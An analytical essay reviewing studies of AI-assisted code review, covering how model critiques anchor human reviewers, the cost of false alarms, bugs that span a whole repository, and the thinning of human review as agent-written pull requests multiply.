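CriticGPT was also trained on the preferences of contractors who favoured accurate critiques without nitpicks. Tufano and colleagues asked ChatGPT only for "a detailed code review", which invites comments on style as well as bugs. Most of the problems they inserted concerned maintenance rather than wrong behaviour, but a program can be tidied in many ways, and ChatGPT often suggested changes that weren't on the researchers' list.

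Code length probably affects anchoring. OpenAI's answers averaged a few hundred tokens, so a contractor who looked where the critique pointed had already seen much of the code. The developers' programs ran from 75 to 528 lines, so developers who did the same could leave far more code unread.

Finally, the studies measured success differently. Tufano and colleagues checked each review against a fixed list of problems. OpenAI's contractors judged whether a critique had missed anything clear and severe, and they could easily overlook a bug that the critique had also missed. That could make the teams look better than they were, although the contractors had a description of one known bug.

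Current critics catch more than GPT-4 did, so they should be able to help more people. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 named about 72% of the known bugs. But people may search less when they trust the critic more. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still warned against over-trusting model-written reviews, citing a controlled experiment in which such reviews redirected people's attention but didn't help them find more high-severity problems.

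Less searching would be a particular problem for training data, because contractors who all start from the same critic's review may all neglect the bugs it misses. In the earlier example, 40% of raters notice a bug, most of the others choose the tidier program, and the sound program wins 58% of comparisons. If the critic always misses this kind of bug and its reviews halve the share of raters who notice it, the sound program wins only 44%, and the reward model learns to prefer the flawed one. This could happen even if the critic raises the average detection rate across all bugs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels, which could make RLHF work less well.

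### Letting the reviewer look first

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the model's review only after the developer has finished their own. By then the developer has searched the whole program, so the model's review can't distract them from parts of it. If developers find 50% of the problems alone, ChatGPT identifies 42% of the ones they missed, and they accept 90% of its correct comments, they end up with 69% of the problems. If ChatGPT identifies only problems they have already found, they stay at 50%.

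The benefit therefore depends on whether models catch what people miss. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that Opus 5 named 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, ChatGPT's suggestions also overlapped little with the human reviewers' comments, but a reviewer would have to dismiss more than half of the additional ones. The researchers planned controlled experiments on how people and models can best share the work.

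Developers who review the code before seeing the critique do a full review and then read another, which takes time. Tufano and colleagues accept that this won't make reviews faster. Reviewers who know a critique is coming may also rush their own review.

Other experiments confirm that the order in which people see things affects what they find. Tufano and colleagues describe one by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 participants were more likely to notice bugs in the files they inspected first. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, existing comments helped 85 participants find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. So directing a reviewer's attention can help or harm, depending on where the bugs are.

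Developers don't necessarily want to look at the code before seeing an assistant's comments. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests. In one review, the assistant began with a summary of the change and a list of possible concerns. In the other, it only answered questions, partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that highlighted lines could distract reviewers from the rest of the code.

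Overall, the developers preferred to start with the assistant's summary, especially when the change was large or the code was unfamiliar. Some said they would rather ask questions if they already knew the code. One worried about becoming "a bit colored by getting the improvements from the LLM" and missing something else. As a compromise, this developer suggested that the assistant first explain what the code does, then let the developer look for problems before saying whether there were any more.

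This design seems sensible. A summary could save the reviewer time without pointing to particular lines, though a wrong summary could still mislead. However, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues didn't test this design, and they studied what developers thought of the assistant, not how many bugs developers caught with it.

The developers' preference for early help with unfamiliar code is understandable but risky, because people who don't know the code are the least able to tell whether a comment is wrong or what the assistant has left out. But they would find few bugs by themselves, so anchoring can hurt them less. Suppose, in the formula above, that reviewers keep 90% of the critic's correct comments and find 20% of the bugs it misses. A critic that catches 42% of the bugs would then greatly help someone who finds only 20% alone, but would not help someone who finds 50%.

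### What extra comments cost a reviewer

False alarms can do harm even when reviewers don't believe them. One of the WirelessCar developers said people who are flooded with false positives stop reading the feedback and then miss the real issues. In the formula, this would reduce the share of correct comments that reviewers keep. If that share fell from 90% to 50%, a critic that caught 75% of the bugs would bring the reviewer's total to only 43%.

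Reviewers may also feel that they have to check everything they see. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta in which a model turned reviewers' comments into proposed code changes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these changes, because they felt responsible for checking the model's work as well as their colleague's. Meta then showed the changes to the code's author but collapsed them for reviewers, which removed the slowdown. The trials tested fixes rather than critiques, but collapsing critiques until the reviewer is ready to open them might also reduce delays.

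*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed experiences among nine experienced developers who used a review tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said that it saved them time. When asked what was wrong with unsatisfactory reviews, four said that the tool sometimes just explained the code, three that it focused on irrelevant areas, and two that it got facts wrong. The tool used open models that are now old, and the survey didn't measure bug detection. The paper also cites an industry study in which a model's reviews improved bug detection but made pull requests take longer to close. The extra time may be worth it, at least where a missed bug would be expensive.

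*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) cites an analysis of 205 pull requests in which reviewers often used ChatGPT's suggestions to support their own comments. Forming a view before seeing the suggestions avoids some anchoring on them, but a reviewer who asks only for support is unlikely to learn about the bugs they missed.

### Tests instead of critiques

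A model can also help by suggesting a test. Take the invented cinema program from earlier, in which the clerk gives three 25s in change when a 50 and a 25 would be better. In a critique, the model might write that the program gives away its smallest notes too soon, but the reviewer would have to follow the code's logic to see whether this matters. With a test, the reviewer would get a queue, such as 25, 25, 25, 25, 50, 100, 50, and the program's answer, "NO". The reviewer could then work out by hand that the clerk can serve everyone, without reading the code.

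Some false alarms are easier to reject when the critique includes a specific input. If the critique is that the program fails on a certain queue, the reviewer can run the program on that queue and see whether it gives the answer described. Wen and colleagues found that people mostly test simple inputs, so a suggested test could also cover cases they tend not to try.

But someone still has to know the correct answer. The 86 programmers who judged model-written assertions recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they would probably accept many tests with the wrong expected result. People can also overlook output that is visibly wrong. Basili and Selby's testers missed 30% of the bugs that their own inputs had exposed. Tests also reveal little about code that is insecure only in unusual circumstances, such as the "/safedir" function, unless the model's tests create those circumstances.

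If a model doesn't know a rule, its tests can miss the same errors as its critiques. None of the four model reviewers in *The Specification as Quality Gate* noticed that a function put medical diagnosis codes in the wrong order. If one of those models had written a test for the function, it would probably have expected the same wrong order, and the faulty code would have passed. A person who knew the rule could correct the expected result, but one who didn't might take the passing test as extra evidence that the code was correct.

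## Reviewing changes across a whole repository

The contractors in the OpenAI study reviewed one block of code at a time, usually a few hundred tokens long, and each inserted bug was in a single known place. Coding agents are models that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. They now submit changes to whole repositories, which hold all of a project's files and their history. A bug in such a change may depend on two files.

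Suppose an agent simplifies the "/safedir" function so that it returns `None` for a forbidden path instead of raising an error:

```python
# files.py, which the agent changed
def get_file_object(path):
    if not is_allowed(path):
        return None            # previously: raise FileAccessError
    return open(path, "r")

# audit.py, which the agent did not change
try:
    get_file_object(path)
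except FileAccessError:
    log_attempt(path)
```

The new function still rejects forbidden paths, but `audit.py` relies on the error to record attempted break-ins, and it now records none. A reviewer who reads only the diff, the list of lines the agent added and removed, cannot see this.

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, only 46% of the bugs from open-source projects and 23% of those from two large private repositories were visible in the diff alone. The odds that a model found a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff, enough to raise a detection rate from 50% to 72%. Models also did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed different kinds of file. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that human reviewers also review large changes less effectively and have more trouble with bugs that depend on code outside the file they are reading.

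The models usually looked in the right place, even when they missed the bug. Leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

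### OpenAI's automated reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained a code reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that can read the whole repository and run code. When they gave GPT-5 the same abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. In the example above, a reviewer with access to the repository could search for every use of `get_file_object` and find `audit.py`.

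As described earlier, this reviewer favours precision, while OpenAI's training checks favour recall. The training checks can use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real projects often has to guess what the developer wanted. Written as a formula, Trębacz and colleagues' rule is that a comment is worth making when

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

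Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm costs another 15. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct is worth 48 − 5 − 3 = 40 minutes. One with a 20% chance is worth 12 − 5 − 12 = −5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even probability is

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

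which is 20 / 75, or about 27%. It changes a lot with the kind of bug:

| Invented minutes | Saved | To check | Per false alarm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Trivial fault | 10 | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| Severe bug | 600 | 5 | 15 | 3% |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to check | 60 | 60 | 15 | 100% |

The last row is realistic. In a talk on her team's work, Maja Trębacz recalled several comments that had seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed that Codex was right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. By this rule, an ordinary bug that takes that long to check isn't worth reporting, even when the reviewer is nearly certain of it. A comment that includes a failing test would be quicker to check and so easier to justify.

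The rule also makes the reviewer leave out some real bugs. If it finds 50 possible bugs, each with a 20% chance of being real, about 10 of them are real. Reporting all 50 would take up 250 more minutes of developers' time than it saved, so the reviewer reports none. This is sensible if the aim is to save developers' time, but it makes the absence of comments weaker evidence that the code is sound.

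### Accepted comments and missed bugs

OpenAI reports that its own reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. It says authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

An acceptance rate leaves out the bugs that the reviewer missed, so it isn't a detection rate. Suppose the reviewer makes one comment on each of 360 pull requests out of 1,000, and 166 of the comments (46%) lead to the repair of a real bug. The acceptance rate is 46% whether 200 or 800 of the 1,000 pull requests contained a bug, but the reviewer caught 83% of the bugs in the first case and 21% in the second.

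Not every accepted comment involves a real bug. An author may accept a nitpick because it is easy to fix, or a false alarm because it sounds right. Authors may also ignore correct comments.

The lower acceptance rate on Codex's pull requests may mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on model-written code, or that people who delegate a change to an agent are less willing to keep working on it. Trębacz and colleagues think the two rates are close enough to suggest that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, though they acknowledge that the pull requests may differ. But the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If it misses one of its own mistakes, it makes no comment, so the mistake doesn't affect the acceptance rate.

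Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives comparable figures for a tool in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then check each other's findings. The tool reported problems in 84% of the company's pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 problems, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, which does not approve pull requests itself.

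The true false-alarm rate is probably higher than 1%, because an engineer who ignores a bad comment doesn't mark it as incorrect. The averages also imply that the tool found fewer than 7.5 problems per 1,000 lines in large changes, compared with more than 10 in small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code with fewer bugs, but the tool may also miss more problems in them, as the models in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues did.

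Trębacz and colleagues came closer to measuring detection in a separate test. They collected serious issues that an earlier review model had reported and the code's author had confirmed, then measured how many the new reviewer found with different amounts of computing. It found a large share even with little computing. But as computing decreased, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code, which suggests that bugs in model-written code may take more work to find.

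The test has the same weakness as OpenAI's set of Human Detected Bugs, because it includes only issues that somebody had already found. If neither model can detect a certain kind of bug, the test will contain no bugs of that kind. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that the test can't show whether a new finding is correct without more human checking.

### Human review as the volume grows

Reviewers can't keep reading every change if agents write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

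The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. In both periods, a person approved roughly half of all pull requests without writing anything.

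These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 110 had no human review. The same company later produced about 3,100, and roughly 990 of those had none, nine times as many as before. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the code and found nothing wrong or hardly looked at it. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

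Reviewers gave AI-authored code at least as much attention as other code. Pull requests with AI-authored code were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The more likely problem is that reviewers had too much code of every kind to check.

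One company may not be typical, and this one had unlimited access to AI tools and many new repositories. On GitHub, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell over roughly the same period. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time.

### What merge and revert rates can show

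He and colleagues looked for signs that thinner review had let more bugs through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes touched the same files.

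A steady merge rate is weak evidence about bugs, because reviewers decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, the merge rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. A revert is better evidence because it usually follows a problem that someone noticed after the merge. But developers have to notice a bug before they can revert the change that caused it, and they often fix the code instead. The table shows how a revert rate can stay flat while bugs become twice as common.

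| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Pull requests with a bug | 100 (10%) | 600 (20%) |
| Bugs that someone notices | 40 (40%) | 120 (20%) |
| Reverts (a quarter of noticed bugs) | 10 | 30 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |

People could plausibly notice a smaller share of bugs if fewer of them read and understand the code. Still, revert rates stayed flat, so AI-authored changes are unlikely to have caused a large wave of obvious failures. He and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They found no sudden drop in quality, but these measures do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

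### Bugs that someone fixed after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) come closest to counting the bugs that reviewers missed in agent-written pull requests. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, they looked for later pull requests that fixed something a merged one had introduced. Each fix had to follow within 30 days and edit at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether it repaired the specific change. When a person rechecked a sample, 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

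Of 4,505 merged agent-written pull requests, 4.5% had such a fix. Over a shorter period that covered both groups, the rates were 3.7% for agent-written pull requests and 2.3% for human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived within a week.

The 4.5% is probably well below the true share of merged changes with bugs. It omits bugs that nobody noticed within a month and those that developers fixed in another file. In the earlier example, a developer might restore the missing log entries by editing only `audit.py`, and the study would not link that fix to the change in `files.py`. The comparison between agents and people is also uncertain, because the same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agent-written changes. If developers who use agents also ask them to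 recheck recent work, they may find more bugs even if the code is no worse.

Even a perfect count of later fixes wouldn't show how often human reviewers miss bugs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review, so many of the bugs may have got through because nobody looked for them. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to count both the bugs that reviewers caught before the merge and those that were merged.

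Yang and colleagues collected bugs that reviewers caught and bugs that were found only later, though not specifically from agent-written code, and found about equal numbers of each. The even split may be partly a product of their method, because they sampled the two groups separately and filtered them differently. It therefore doesn't establish that human review catches half of the bugs anyone eventually finds, though that rate would be in line with the older experiments. Counting bugs that nobody ever reported would lower the rate.

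Automated analysis can find some problems without waiting for a person to report them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to fix bugs in Python projects. Most of the problems remaining in the code were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less frequent but often severe. Differences between agents in the number of problems mostly reflected the size of their changes. The researchers conclude that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

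### Patches that pass automated tests

Human reviewers also catch problems that automated tests miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 agent-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

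That estimate allows for maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than their pass rates on the tests.

Half of the patches failed review, but not all because of bugs. Some broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The study also doesn't show how many bugs the maintainers missed, because METR had no independent record of the bugs in the patches. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual tests, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human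 developer would normally revise a patch after feedback.

These patches were also small. The human-written solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, much smaller test on tasks where that average was over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the patches they reviewed ready to merge. Size may explain part of the difference, but the model was also older and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

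A review by another model doesn't necessarily help a patch pass the tests. In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches for 12 real issues and reviewed each other's work. Each model could then revise its own patches. Of the 40 runs that finished, 4 passed the hidden tests before the review, and the same 4 passed afterwards.

The experiment gave the reviewer little chance to help, because it saw only the diff, had no tools and could reply only once. It therefore lacked the repository access that Trębacz and colleagues found so useful. For 9 of the 12 issues, the models received only the title, and no patch for those issues passed at any stage. A reviewer can hardly correct a patch when neither model has been told what the patch should do. Even if the 36 failures were independent, a review process that fixes 8% of failed patches on average would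 fix none of them about 5% of the time. The failures came from repeated runs on a few issues, so a larger benefit remains possible.

### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already begun to see people assume code was safe to deploy once the automated reviewer approved it.

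Suppose 20% of changes contain a serious bug, and an automated reviewer flags 70% of those and 10% of the sound ones. A change that gets a clean review still has about an 8% chance of containing a serious bug. Large changes are probably more likely to contain serious bugs, and the reviewer probably catches a smaller share of them. If 60% of large changes contain a serious bug and the reviewer flags half of those, the risk after a clean review is about 45%.

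The harm from over-reliance depends on how good the automated reviewer is. In the next example, 200 out of 1,000 changes contain a bug. Without an automated reviewer, human reviewers catch half of these, so 100 get through. With one, developers fix everything it catches, and human reviewers then either search as carefully as before or mostly trust the result.

| Invented numbers of bugs that get through | Automated reviewer catches 70% | Automated reviewer catches a third |
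|---|---|---|
| People catch half of what it misses | 30 | 67 |
| People catch a tenth of what it misses | 54 | 120 |

Careless people using the better reviewer let fewer bugs through than careful people working without one, but careless people using the weaker reviewer let more through. The two reviewers' detection rates are close to the best results in the two benchmarks described earlier, so a team could be in either position without knowing it.

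Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82% of the bugs in their benchmark. This figure combines the half that people originally caught with the 64% of the rest that the model found. It assumes that people would search just as carefully with the model's review available and would accept all its correct comments. Yang and colleagues also found that people were relatively better at catching maintenance problems and models at catching severe bugs, so neither can simply replace the other.

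OpenAI tries to detect over-reliance by monitoring how often merged pull requests later need bug fixes. Trębacz and colleagues report that such fixes have become less common, which is encouraging, but they give no figures. The measure also depends on somebody noticing the bugs, which becomes less likely if developers stop reading code that the reviewer has passed.
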